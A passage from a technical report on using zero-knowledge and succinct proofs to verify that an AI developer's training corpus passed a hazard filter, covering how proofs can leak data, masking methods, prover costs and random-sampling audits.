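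The later steps of the proof can leak as well. To test whether the opened values are consistent, the prover repeatedly folds the data to half its length. Haböck and Al Kindi show that each fold also halves any randomness the prover has mixed into the data, until too little is left to hide the data in the last step. They list Plonky2 and Triton, along with RISC Zero's zkVM, as systems whose treatment of zero knowledge had gaps. The developers of all three have since closed these gaps.

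### How much a short proof can carry

A proof can reveal no more bits of information than it contains. If a single 100-kilobyte proof covers the 4-terabyte corpus of the running example, the verifier learns at most 100 kilobytes about the corpus from it, or one part in 40 million. Kitagawa, Matsuda and Yamakawa use this limit in *NIZK from SNARG* to build a proof system that is fully zero knowledge. They treat a succinct proof as a leak of bounded size and combine it with a keyed function that stays secure when part of its key leaks.

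The limit is useful only if the developer combines everything into one proof. A billion separate 100-kilobyte proofs, one for each document, total 100 terabytes. That is 25 times the size of the corpus, so the limit no longer rules anything out. Kitagawa and colleagues had the same problem. Their first attempt used many separate proofs about one secret key, which together could be longer than the key, so they replaced them with a single proof. A developer can do the same for a filter with recursion, as long as the verifier receives only the final proof.

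The limit also does not determine which information leaks. Champion and Wu point out in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge from Non-Interactive Batch Arguments* that a proof about a large batch of statements can be short relative to the batch and still contain all the private data used to prove a few of them. A 100-kilobyte proof could hold 25 complete documents of 4 kilobytes each. Ordinary proof systems do not copy documents into their proofs, but this is not because the proofs are small. Some succinct proofs without zero knowledge are too large for the limit to help at all. Solberg's proof, for example, is thousands of times larger than the text it covers.

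### Recovering a secret from repeated proofs

*Chosen-Instance Attack* (2024), a post by Nicolas Mohnblatt for the investment firm Bain Capital Crypto, describes an attack that recovers an entire witness from succinct proofs without zero knowledge. He wrote it to counter the belief that succinct proofs are too short to leak. Most succinct proof systems encode the witness as a polynomial and reveal its value at one or more points. Since d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree d, an attacker who collects that many can calculate the polynomial and recover the witness.

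With Fiat–Shamir, the points come from a hash of the statement and the prover's messages, so requesting the same proof twice reveals nothing new. The attacker instead requests proofs of many slightly different statements that share a witness. Many applications make this easy because they require a fresh number in every proof to prevent reuse. Hash-based systems are especially vulnerable because they usually open 20 to 50 values per proof.

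Mohnblatt's theme became a puzzle in a cryptography contest, which Leip explains in *Breaking Down the Puzzles in ZK Hack V*. Contestants received 64 proofs that someone knew a certain private key. The organisers had switched off the randomness that normally hides the witness. Each proof contained three values of a polynomial with 64 coefficients. From these 192 values, contestants could calculate the polynomial and the key, although 22 of the proofs would have been enough.

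A single proof can reveal a secret value if the attacker knows the rest of the data. LambdaClass' *First Lambda-Ingo ZK CTF* describes a 2023 contest in which the prover revealed one value of a polynomial that encoded eight numbers. Contestants knew seven of the numbers, so they could solve for the eighth and use it to calculate a second secret.

These were exercises with tiny secrets, and there appears to be no published attack on a proof about a training corpus. If each proof reveals 50 values, an attacker would need 20 billion proofs to recover 10¹² tokens, which is more than any developer would issue. But if a 1,000-token document had its own polynomial, an attacker could recover it from about 20 proofs. A developer might issue that many by making a new proof about the document for each new customer or each change to the filter's threshold.

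### Testing a guess against the hash tree

A verifier who already suspects what a document says needs much less information to confirm it. In the four-document tree, a verifier who receives the path for d₃ also receives h₄. If they have a copy of an article, they can hash it, and a match with h₄ shows that the article is in the corpus.

Each path exposes only one neighbouring document to this test, because the hashes higher up cover two or more documents and the verifier would have to guess all of them at once. An auditor who opens 1,000 random documents can therefore test guesses about up to 1,000 others. If the developer instead publishes a separate proof for every document, with the document's hash in the statement, anyone can check whether a given text is in the corpus.

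The guess has to be exact to the comma, which protects long texts that the verifier has never seen, but not texts in which only a small detail is unknown. If the verifier knows the wording of a patient's letter except for the date of birth, it can cover a whole century by trying fewer than 40,000 dates. The proof system's own hash trees can have the same problem. If a leaf holds a single number below 2³¹, a computer can try all two billion possibilities in minutes, so the verifier can use each neighbouring hash to recover another value that the prover did not mean to open.

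A similar weakness affected gnark, a software library for succinct proofs. Its commitment multiplied each secret value by a public point on an elliptic curve and added up the results, so an attacker could guess the values, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the commitment. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024), this broke the library's zero-knowledge property whenever a user committed to private data. The proposed fix adds one random term to the sum.

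### Salting the leaves

Salting prevents this in a hash tree. The developer adds a secret random string to each document before hashing it, which makes the tree a hiding commitment. The hash h₄ becomes H(s₄, d₄), and to open d₃, the developer also sends s₃. Each document needs a different string, because opening one document would reveal a shared string and let the recipient test guesses about all the others.

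Salting adds little storage or computation. At 32 bytes each, the salts for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes, less than 1% of the corpus, and the developer can derive them all from one secret key instead of storing them. Salting also increases the amount of hashing by around 1%.

But salting protects only the leaves the prover doesn't open. The prover still opens some of the encoded data and sends the sumcheck messages. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) notes that salted leaves allow the conversion of an interactive protocol into a hash-based proof to *preserve* zero knowledge, so the interactive protocol must already have it. According to a16z crypto, the sumcheck messages alone kept earlier versions of Jolt from being zero knowledge.

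### What zero knowledge leaves exposed

Zero knowledge does not hide the public statement, which for statement 1 would normally include the root, the number of retained documents and the filter's code. A competitor could learn the size of the corpus from it, and anyone could read the blocklist to see which terms the developer considers hazardous. The developer can disguise the number of documents by adding empty ones up to a round figure, and can keep the classifier's weights secret by publishing only a hiding commitment to them. The classifier's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) is harder to hide. Sanjaya and colleagues assume the verifier knows it, as in the earlier systems they build on.

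The verdict also reveals something about the corpus. If every retained document passed a public filter, the corpus contains no text that the filter rejects, and the verifier can run the filter on any text to see whether it is ruled out. Revealing this is usually the purpose of the proof, but answers to more specific questions can add up. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* presents ZkAudit, a system in which a developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, then answers each audit request by computing some function of the data or the model and releasing the result with a zero-knowledge proof. A copyright holder could ask whether a certain book was in the training data. Each proof reveals only the answer, but a thousand answers would make a partial catalogue of the corpus. Zero knowledge does not restrict which questions are asked or how many, so someone has to set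 those limits separately.

The definition also covers only the prover's messages. If proving time depends on the documents, a verifier who measures it may learn something about them.

### Which secrets are at risk

A plain succinct proof poses the least risk for hazardous text. The witness for statement 1 contains only retained documents, so the proof cannot leak a document that the filter removed unless the filter missed another copy. The witness does include any hazardous documents that the filter missed. A verifier could use the proof to test a guess at one of them, but this would only confirm text that the verifier already has. The proof may also reveal a few equations about the witness, but these would not give the verifier instructions for altering a virus.

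Personal data is at greater risk because the missing detail may be short and easy to guess. A person's presence in a corpus can alone be sensitive, for example if the documents come from a medical forum. Salting prevents an attacker from testing guesses against the document hashes, but the proof's messages and opened values can still leak information.

Many trade secrets about a corpus are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it includes a certain publisher's archive. Limiting a proof to 100 kilobytes does little to protect such an answer, which takes only one bit. Mohnblatt warns that even a single proof can serve as a fingerprint of its witness. A competitor might assemble a candidate corpus from public datasets and run the published filter on it. Salting would stop the competitor from comparing roots, but not from calculating the candidate's sumcheck messages and comparing them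 with those in the proof. The candidate would have to match the real corpus exactly, so this threatens a developer who relies on public datasets more than one with a private collection.

Repeated proofs are most dangerous for secret weights, because the same classifier processes every document. Suppose each proof opens 50 values of a polynomial that encodes the classifier's 400 million weights. An attacker would need at least 8 million proofs to recover them, less than 1% of the number a document-by-document scheme would produce. A single combined proof would reveal only 50 values. A developer who publishes the classifier has no classifier weights to protect. For statement 2, the witness also includes the trained model's weights, which are far more valuable. Sanjaya and colleagues cite GPT-4's training cost of $40 million as a reason companies do not reveal such weights.

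## How zero knowledge is added and what leaving it out saves

Sumcheck messages and opened values leak information about the witness because the prover calculates them directly from it. To prevent this, the prover mixes in random numbers in a way that keeps the verifier's checks working. It needs about as many random numbers as it reveals values, and a succinct proof reveals few values compared with the size of the computation. Zero knowledge therefore tends to add little to the work of proving, although it adds a lot with some methods and in some situations.

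### Masking a sumcheck

In the earlier example, the prover showed that a hidden list adds up to 7, using the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. To hide the list, the prover also picks a random polynomial, such as R(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 3x₁ + 8x₂. The values of this R at the four labels add up to 26.

1. The prover commits to g and R and announces the totals 7 and 26.
2. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2.
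3. They run sumcheck on R + 2g, which should have the total 26 + 2×7 = 40.

The first message is now 16X + 12 instead of 5X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 12 and 28, which add up to 40, so the check works as before. The verifier doesn't know R, and for every line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, some mask would have produced the same message. The message therefore reveals nothing about the list except its total.

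The prover must commit before it learns the multiplier. Otherwise, a prover that falsely claimed a total of 12 could misstate the mask's total by just enough to cancel the error. If it commits first, the two errors cancel with probability only 1/p.

The mask can be very small. A list of 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion, takes 40 rounds. In each round the prover sends three numbers, one of which can be computed from the other two and the previous round. A mask with 81 random coefficients, two for each round and one for the total, is enough to hide these messages.

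The verifier still needs g(3, 5) at the end, so that value remains exposed. Chiesa and colleagues proved in 2017 that their zero-knowledge sumcheck reveals nothing else, because a simulator can imitate the whole exchange by looking up a single value of g. In an earlier version, the simulator had to look up a new value for each of the verifier's queries, and the number of lookups would have grown exponentially in protocols that chain sumchecks together. To hide the last value as well, Chiesa and colleagues encode the witness as a random polynomial of slightly higher degree, which has the correct values at the labels and unpredictable values elsewhere.

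Sanjaya and colleagues apply the same principle to commitments that several proofs share. The model's public architecture determines how often the prover will open each commitment, so the prover can count the openings in advance and make the mask large enough for all of them.

### Randomised traces and blinding rows

STARKs and other hash-based systems store the record of a computation, called the trace, in a table. They encode each column as a polynomial whose values at certain points are the column's entries. Haböck and Al Kindi describe how to hide a column by adding a random multiple of a polynomial that is zero at those points.

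Suppose a column has the entries 2 and 1 at the points 0 and 1. Modulo 11, its polynomial is 2 − x. The prover picks a random r and adds r·x(x − 1), which leaves both entries unchanged. At the point 3, the value changes from 10 to 10 + 6r, and each of the 11 possible results comes from exactly one r. Opening the value at 3 therefore reveals nothing about the entries. Opening a second point would leak information about them, because the prover used only one random number.

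A full STARK needs more random numbers, because the prover also opens polynomials that it calculates from the trace. For a typical case with 50 queries to the hash tree, one query in a field four times as large, and constraints of degree 3, the formula in Haböck and Al Kindi's note gives 266 random numbers per column, and a column may have a million entries. The prover also needs one random polynomial to stop the folding steps from exposing the data.

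They estimate that all this multiplies the arithmetic for each column by at most about 1 + 4/(3 log₂ n), where n is the column's length. For a million entries, that is an increase of less than 7%. When the table has many columns, these changes leave the hashing work about the same. Their proof assumes that the verifier chooses its points honestly, which is reasonable under Fiat–Shamir because the points come from a hash function.

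Plonk-type systems, which also use tables, can leave some rows free of constraints and fill them with random values. These blinding rows usually take up a tiny part of the table. But the number of rows has to be a power of two, so adding them to a table that the computation already fills doubles its size. Haböck and Al Kindi warn that if the blinding rows are placed in certain regular patterns, folding removes most of their randomness, and the prover needs the extra random polynomial here too.

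### Wrapping one proof in another

A developer can also produce an ordinary succinct proof, keep it secret, and use a second, zero-knowledge system to prove that it has a proof the verifier would accept. The first proof is part of the second proof's witness, so nothing in it reaches the verifier.

This is the heavy extra layer that most zkVMs need. The second prover must turn the first verifier's work into equations and prove them. a16z crypto adds that wrapping often requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy that number. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs, so a rival state would have good reason to reject such a system unless it took part in the setup.

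The extra computation matters less for a training corpus. A developer that combines many proofs through recursion already has to prove that it checked the earlier ones. It sends only the last proof to the verifier, so only that proof has to be zero knowledge.

### Hiding the messages and folding in a random solution

Only Jolt's sumcheck messages leaked information, so its developers could leave the rest of the system unchanged. One way to hide these messages comes from Hyrax, a 2017 proof system. Its prover sends a hiding commitment in place of each message and adds a small zero-knowledge proof for every multiplication that the verifier would have carried out. Kothapalli and Setty point out in *HyperNova* that the verifier then has to perform public-key operations, which take far longer than checking ordinary numbers. They show how to avoid this by folding, a technique that combines two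 solutions to equations of the same form into one.

Jolt's version, NovaBlindFold, works as follows:

1. The prover sends hiding commitments instead of its sumcheck messages.
2. Both sides write the checks that the verifier would have made on those messages as a set of equations.
3. The prover makes up a random solution to equations of the same form and commits to it.
4. The Fiat–Shamir hash supplies a multiplier, and the prover adds that multiple of the random solution to the real one.
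5. The prover shows that the combined solution satisfies the combined equations.

The message 5X + 1 has the coefficients 1 and 5, and the verifier's check is 2×1 + 5 = 7. Suppose the prover's random solution is 4 and 9, for which 2×4 + 9 = 17. If the multiplier is 3, the combined solution is 1 + 3×4 = 13 and 5 + 3×9 = 32. The verifier knows the totals 7 and 17, so it can confirm that 2×13 + 32 = 7 + 3×17. Since it doesn't know the random solution, it can't learn anything more about the message from 13 and 32.

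The prover can't substitute other numbers for 13 and 32, because the verifier adds three times the second commitment to the first, which gives a commitment to the combined solution.

Adding equations that contain multiplication requires a correction. For example, 2×3 = 6 and 4×5 = 20 are both right, but adding them term by term gives 6×8 = 26, which is off by 22. The equations therefore include an error term, and the prover commits to the numbers it needs for the correction before it learns the multiplier.

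The extra work is small because the equations describe only the verifier's checks, not the computation itself. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for neural networks and reports how many equations it needs. Each sumcheck round needs one more equation than the degree of its message, so 40 rounds of degree 2 need 120 equations. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size.

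a16z crypto reported in 2026 that NovaBlindFold made Jolt's proofs about 3 kilobytes longer, with essentially no increase in proving time. The increase is so small partly because one commitment can replace several numbers in a message, which makes the hidden version of the original proof shorter. To save more space, Jolt's prover does not send the combined solution in full but gives a short proof that it is valid. That proof doesn't have to be zero knowledge, since the combined solution is no longer sensitive.

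Benno and colleagues report that proving one run of GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, takes about 38 seconds on a laptop. Their breakdown of that time has no entry for hiding the messages, and the listed steps account for almost all of it. Either the hiding takes very little time or the benchmark leaves it out.

The method depends on commitments that can be added together, such as those built from elliptic curves. Ordinary hash tree commitments cannot be added, so a hash-based system like Solberg's would need random masks in its trace instead.

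### When hiding the data costs more

Keeping the weights confidential can make a proof take much longer to generate. If the verifier can't see the weights, the developer has to prove that the run used the ones it committed to earlier, because it could otherwise substitute another classifier. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Artemis* that, with existing methods, this check took more than 90% of the proving time for some models. Their method cuts the overhead of the check for VGG, an image classifier, from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1.

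Leaving out zero knowledge removes much of this overhead without a new method. Lycklama and colleagues note that EZKL, a tool for proving what a machine-learning model computed, omits the random values that would hide the weights and so links the proof to the commitment with almost no overhead. They also criticise a proposed shortcut that was meant to be zero knowledge but leaks information when a developer makes many proofs about the same commitment, as a developer would when running one classifier on a stream of documents.

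Publishing the classifier avoids the problem for the weights, because the verifier can then commit to them itself, but the confidential corpus still needs a commitment.

### How much work proving takes

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang timed six proof systems and compared some with an ordinary run on the same machine. Sanjaya and colleagues made a similar comparison for zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove a 0.095-second run on 64 tokens. *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, from a16z crypto, gives a figure for Lattice Jolt, a version of the Jolt zkVM released in September 2026.

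| System | Computation | Prover overhead | Zero knowledge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | language model | 41–50 | no | Solberg |
| VeriDP | training step for a very small model | 92–143 | yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters | 249–341 | yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 on 64 tokens | about 1,560 | yes | Sanjaya and colleagues |
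| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters | 5,000–11,100 | yes | Xia and colleagues |
| Lattice Jolt | ordinary programs | about 10,000 | not yet | a16z crypto |

Systems without zero knowledge have some of the lowest and some of the highest figures in the table, so hiding the data cannot explain most of the variation.

The ratios for zkLLM and VeriLoRA may understate the overhead, because the proof and the ordinary run don't seem to cover the same part of the model. For 2,048 tokens, zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer, and its ratio of 249 implies that the ordinary run took 0.19 seconds. That is a plausible time for all 32 layers on the GPU used, an Nvidia A100, but about 30 times too long for one layer. If the ordinary run did cover the whole model, proving the whole model would take about 8,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it.

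VeriLoRA's ratio of 11,100, by contrast, seems too high. With a proof time of 253 seconds, it implies that an ordinary training step takes 0.023 seconds, but even at peak speed an A100 needs about 0.09 seconds to run 2,048 tokens through 7 billion parameters once. VeriLoRA itself reports an overhead of about 1,000. For whole models, a range of 1,000 to 10,000 therefore seems more realistic for these two systems than 249 to 11,100.

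In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate a much higher overhead of 500,000 for running the language model Llama-13B rather than training it. They took zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to prove a single token and compared it with an ordinary speed of 668 tokens a second. But Xia and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens. Correcting for this gives an overhead of about 260. This is probably too low, because 668 tokens a second appears to be a speed for generating text, and a GPU can read existing text much faster. If the A100 ran at the speed implied above, the overhead would be around 2,000.

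### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues divide proving time into eight categories: generating the witness, sumcheck, lookups, commitments, openings, hashing and encoding, moving data, and everything else. None of them is for blinding. This suggests blinding takes little of that time but doesn't prove it, because the other categories would include any time it takes.

No category takes the most time in every system. In zkLLM, openings took the most time with 1,024 tokens, at 35.9%, but with 2,048 tokens they took 25.5% and generating the witness took 44.0%. For VeriLoRA's model with 7 billion parameters, openings fell from 46.7% of the time with 64 tokens to 26.1% with 2,048, while lookups took between 27% and 39%. Another system, Expander, spent 80–85% of its time on sumchecks in a test on a single block of a model.

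Most of these costs come from the number of intermediate values. One fine-tuning step for the 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. GPUs are also built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits.

VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the commitments to the model's fixed weights, whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. A filter uses the same classifier for every document, so a developer could spread this time over many documents by proving them together.

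### What this means for the running example

Running the filter in the example takes about 560 GPU-hours. The table below multiplies this by three overheads and uses the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Prover overhead | GPU-hours to prove the filter | Cost | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28,000 | $70,000 | about a tenth |
| 300 | 170,000 | $420,000 | about 60% |
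| 10,000 | 5.6 million | $14 million | about 19 times |

These figures are rough, because the overheads come from other models and Lattice Jolt's figure is for ordinary processor instructions, not GPU operations. But they show that the choice of proof system affects the compute needed far more than adding zero knowledge does. At an overhead of 300, a randomised trace that added 7% would take about 11,000 more GPU-hours, which is 20 times the compute used to run the filter but a small part of the compute used for the proof. With a method like NovaBlindFold, the addition could be close to zero.

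A blocklist is much easier to prove than a classifier. If searching the text takes 10 processor instructions per byte, searching the 4-terabyte corpus would take 4×10¹³ instructions. Lattice Jolt can prove more than 10 million instructions a second on a MacBook, so one laptop would need about 46 days, and 46 laptops about a day. A filter that uses only a blocklist, like the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues, could be practical to prove even with a general-purpose zkVM.

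For now, leaving out zero knowledge saves more by widening the choice of systems than by reducing the work within any one of them. Neither Solberg's system, which has the lowest overhead in the table, nor Lattice Jolt hides the witness. a16z crypto has announced a companion paper that adds zero knowledge to Lattice Jolt, so part of this advantage may not last. Leaving out zero knowledge also makes a system simpler, with fewer places for mistakes. PLONK, gnark and RISC Zero all had flaws in their zero knowledge that ordinary testing could easily miss, because a proof without enough randomness still passes the verifier's checks.

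### Zero knowledge without succinctness

A developer can make the opposite choice by keeping the data secret and giving up short proofs. The prover then doesn't have to encode the whole witness and build a succinct proof about it, so proving can take much less work. However, the amount of communication grows with the size of the computation being proved. There are two main families of such proofs.

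In an MPC-in-the-head proof (MPC stands for multi-party computation), the prover simulates participants who compute something together without showing each other their data. The prover splits the witness into random shares, for example 7 = 3 + 9 + 6 modulo 11, and gives one share to each of three imaginary participants. It then records everything each participant would see, commits to the three records, and lets the verifier open two of them. Two shares reveal nothing about the witness without the third.

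If the prover has cheated, at least one pair of records is inconsistent, so the verifier has at least a one-in-three chance of finding the error. The prover repeats the procedure until the chance of escaping detection is negligible. With three participants, 219 repetitions bring that chance below 2⁻¹²⁸. Newer versions use more participants and fewer repetitions. The prover can apply Fiat–Shamir to the result, so anyone can check it.

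The other family uses vector oblivious linear evaluation, or VOLE. A preparatory protocol gives the verifier a secret key D. For every secret value w, it gives the prover a random tag M and the verifier the number K = M + wD. Working modulo 11, suppose D = 6, w = 3 and M = 4, so K = 22 = 0. The verifier learns nothing about w from K, because M is random. If the prover later tries to change w to 5, it has to produce the tag 3, which it can calculate only if it knows D. In a large field, its chance of guessing the tag is negligible.

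Adding two secret values takes no communication because both sides can add their own numbers, but multiplying them requires the prover to send more data. Such a proof usually convinces only one verifier, because anyone who knows the verifier's key, D, can change the values at will. A regulator could therefore have forged the record of its own exchange with the developer.

Communication is a serious obstacle for a large corpus. Even if a protocol handles matrix products efficiently and the prover sends only 100,000 8-byte numbers per token, the total for the 10¹² tokens in the running example is 800 petabytes, or 200,000 times the size of the corpus. For training, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) estimates that adapting an earlier cryptographic protocol to a small job would take about 40 times as long as the paper's own method, in which an auditor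 repeats the training, and need about 10,000 times as much data.

These proofs are therefore better suited to small claims, such as showing one regulator that a sample of a few thousand documents passes the filter. For the whole corpus, the developer would have to send the verifier far more data than the documents themselves contain.

### Filters that consult someone outside the program

Zero knowledge can also be impossible, even if the verifier is willing to do a lot of work. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no method can give a zero-knowledge proof for every computation that consults an "oracle", an outside source of answers such as a physician or a laboratory test.

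Their proof uses a huge table of random bits, which the prover and verifier can read only by asking the oracle for one entry at a time. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the row's label is the secret. Suppose a cheating prover picks a random row and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that row were all zeros. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle about that row. So a verifier who can catch cheats must also ask about an honest prover's row, and so learns the secret.

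The filters discussed so far are fixed programs, so they don't have this problem. But a developer might have biologists review borderline documents, and a verifier who wanted to check those decisions would have to ask a biologist about the same documents. The theorem rules out a general method of proof for filters of this kind, but it doesn't rule out proofs for particular ones, since human judgments are not random bits.

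Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız also offer a solution, in which the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. The prover can then show that it holds valid signatures without revealing the questions. The proof can be both succinct and zero knowledge, and its security requires only the kind of hash function that Merkle trees use. In the filtering example, each biologist would sign "keep" decisions with a personal key. The verifier would have to trust the biologists to sign only their real judgments and to protect their keys.

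### How long each guarantee has to last

Soundness only has to hold until the verifier has checked the proof. If someone discovers in 2040 how to forge such proofs, a proof that a regulator checked in 2026 remains good evidence, because the developer could not have used the method when it made the proof. The regulator only needs a reliable record of the date. The commitment has to stay binding for longer if the developer keeps making new proofs about the same corpus, for example to show that it trained a later model on that corpus.

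Secrecy has to last as long as the data is sensitive, which may be decades for medical records. A verifier can store a proof and attack it years later with better methods or a quantum computer, and the developer can't take the proof back. A developer choosing a zero-knowledge system should therefore examine the assumptions behind secrecy more closely than those behind soundness.

The elliptic-curve commitments in *Jolt Atlas* have the form yG + bH, where y is the secret value, b is a random number, and G and H are public points. For every possible y, some b gives the same commitment, so even unlimited computing power cannot recover y from the commitment alone. Someone with a large quantum computer could open the commitment to a false value, which would threaten the soundness of future proofs, but the values in old proofs would stay hidden. The secrecy of a salted hash tree is less absolute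 because it depends on the hash function.

Lattice Jolt replaces elliptic curves with lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) because quantum computers are expected to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Its soundness depends on Module-SIS, the assumption that short solutions to certain equations with a lattice structure are hard to find. a16z crypto calls this assumption standard and well studied, and notes that the signature standard ML-DSA relies on the same family of assumptions.

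If someone broke Module-SIS, regulators could still rely on the Lattice Jolt proofs they had already checked. Whether the data behind those proofs stays secret depends on how the developers add zero knowledge. Masks that no amount of computing power can remove will keep the data hidden, but if the developers rely on another lattice assumption, such as Module-LWE, a future attack on that assumption could expose data from every proof a verifier has kept.

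## Checking the filter when the auditor can see the data

An auditor who may read the retained corpus does not need a cryptographic proof to check statement 1, that the filter marks every retained document "keep". The auditor can run the filter on some or all of the documents. The commitment is still useful because it stops the developer from swapping documents after learning which ones the auditor wants to see.

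### Drawing the sample

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer commits to the retained corpus and gives the auditor the root and the number of documents.
2. The auditor picks random positions in the list of documents.
3. The developer sends the documents at those positions, each with its path of hashes.
4. The auditor checks every path against the root and runs the filter on every document.

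A single "remove" result from the filter disproves the claim. A document the developer fails to produce should also count as a violation, since otherwise the developer could claim to have lost the incriminating ones. The auditor does not ask for the raw corpus, because the claim concerns only what the developer kept.

If the auditor picks the positions, outsiders have to trust that it didn't agree on them with the developer beforehand. Computing the positions by hashing the root, as in the Fiat–Shamir step, would be worse. If a sample catches a dishonest developer 95% of the time, one root in 20 gives a sample that the developer would pass. The developer can get a new root by changing a single salt and computing about 30 hashes, so it could find a root that passes in a fraction of a second. To reduce the developer's chance per attempt to one in 2¹⁰⁰, the auditor would need to sample about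 23 times as many documents.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) offers a better method, called NoCherry. The developer registers its commitment with several independent servers, which return signed and dated receipts. A public network publishes a random value a few seconds later, which neither the developer nor the auditor can predict, and this value determines the positions of the documents the developer must open. Anyone can check afterwards that the developer opened the right ones. They have to trust only that most of the network isn't colluding and that at least one of the required servers is honest.

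A dishonest developer could still register several commitments and show only the one with the luckiest sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, for a set of 1,000 items with 10 bad ones and a 10% sample, five attempts raise the chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. Each server therefore accepts only one commitment under a name agreed in advance, and whoever relies on the audit checks what the servers hold under that name.

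The developer can also weaken the sample when it builds the corpus. It could join a thousand hazardous papers into one document, which a random draw would almost never hit. A limit on document length prevents this. The developer could also add a billion harmless documents and never train on them, which halves the rate of hazardous documents without removing any. The auditor should therefore set its target as the number of flagged documents it is willing to miss, not as a percentage.

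### How many documents to check

Let f be the share of retained documents that the filter would mark "remove". A random document passes with probability 1 − f, and n random documents all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The auditor therefore finds at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of detection, n has to be about 3/f, and for a 99% chance, about 4.6/f. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% therefore increases n by about half, while keeping the same chance of detection when f is half as large doubles n.

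The formula allows the auditor to draw the same document twice, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the corpus. For larger samples, a simpler formula is the chance that the auditor misses every flagged document. If the auditor reads a share s of the corpus and there are 10 flagged documents, that chance is (1 − s)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when s is about 26%.

The table applies this to the running example, with a billion documents of 1,000 tokens and GPU time at $2.50 an hour.

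| Flagged documents in the corpus | Documents to check for 95% detection | Text to read | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (0.1%) | about 3,000 | 12 megabytes | 6 seconds | under 1 cent |
| 1,000 (one in a million) | about 3 million (0.3%) | 12 gigabytes | 1.7 hours | about $4 |
| 10 | 259 million (26%) | 1 terabyte | 145 hours | about $360 |
| 1 | 950 million (95%) | 3.8 terabytes | 530 hours | about $1,300 |
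| any number, with certainty | all | 4 terabytes | 560 hours | about $1,400 |

If all 3 million sampled documents pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the corpus contains fewer than about 1,000 flagged documents. If one fails, the best estimate for the whole corpus is about 330, but the result is consistent with anything from 8 to 1,900. In that case, it makes sense to run the filter on the whole corpus.

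Whether 1,000 documents are too many depends on how they got there. If the filter missed them by accident, they probably matter little, because it misses more than that even when it works as described. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist missed 1.79% of the hazardous documents in its test set. If a raw corpus held a million hazardous documents, a filter with that miss rate would let about 18,000 through.

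But a developer who deliberately keeps documents can choose the most useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues derived their filter from a collection of only 24,453 papers, which was meant to cover the whole range of risky biology. A thousand well-chosen papers could be a substantial part of such a collection, and the developer could repeat them many times during training. An auditor who suspects deliberate cheating should therefore pay the $1,400 to check everything.

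### What succinctness is worth for this step

At a prover overhead of 50, proving the whole filtering run costs $70,000, which would pay for about 17,000 samples of 3 million documents each.

Newer systems have not changed this much. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what a GPU deployment takes to read the same text. At that rate, proving the filter would take about 40,000 to 52,000 GPU-hours and cost about $100,000 to $130,000. That is a good price for a zero-knowledge system, but an auditor who can already see the documents has little use for the secrecy.

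For this auditor, a succinct proof saves at most the cost of re-running the filter. Even a re-run that took the 2,900 GPU-hours O'Brien and colleagues needed for their own corpus would cost about $7,000, and a proof would have to cover most of the same extra work. Succinctness is worth more to a verifier who isn't allowed to see the documents and so can't re-run the filter.

### Making a full re-run cheaper

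If the filter has two stages, the auditor can check every document without running the classifier on all of them. It can search the whole corpus for the blocklist terms on ordinary processors, then run the classifier only on the documents that contain enough of those terms.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 6.9×10¹⁹ operations on the pretraining documents, about 17% of what the usual rule of thumb gives for reading all 500 billion tokens. The blocklist sent only 8.42% of the documents to the classifier, so these were probably about twice as long as the average. Using a blocklist first in this way would cut the full re-run in the example to roughly 100 GPU-hours, or $250, which is less than the 26% sample costs.

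The auditor can also check sources more thoroughly where hazards are likely. The design in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes each document's source and licence in its hash, so the developer can't relabel documents later. Suppose scientific papers make up 1% of the corpus. Running the classifier on all 10 million of them takes under 6 GPU-hours if they are of average length, and finds every paper that the classifier would flag. The auditor can then randomly sample the rest of the corpus to check for papers that the developer filed under the wrong source.

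### An auditor without GPUs

A small sample doesn't require a GPU. Running the classifier on 3,000 documents takes 2.4×10¹⁵ operations, or 40 minutes on a server processor that sustains 10¹² operations a second. Running it on 3 million documents would take four weeks on the same processor. The auditor could rent a GPU for two hours instead, but the developer may not want its documents on a third party's machines.

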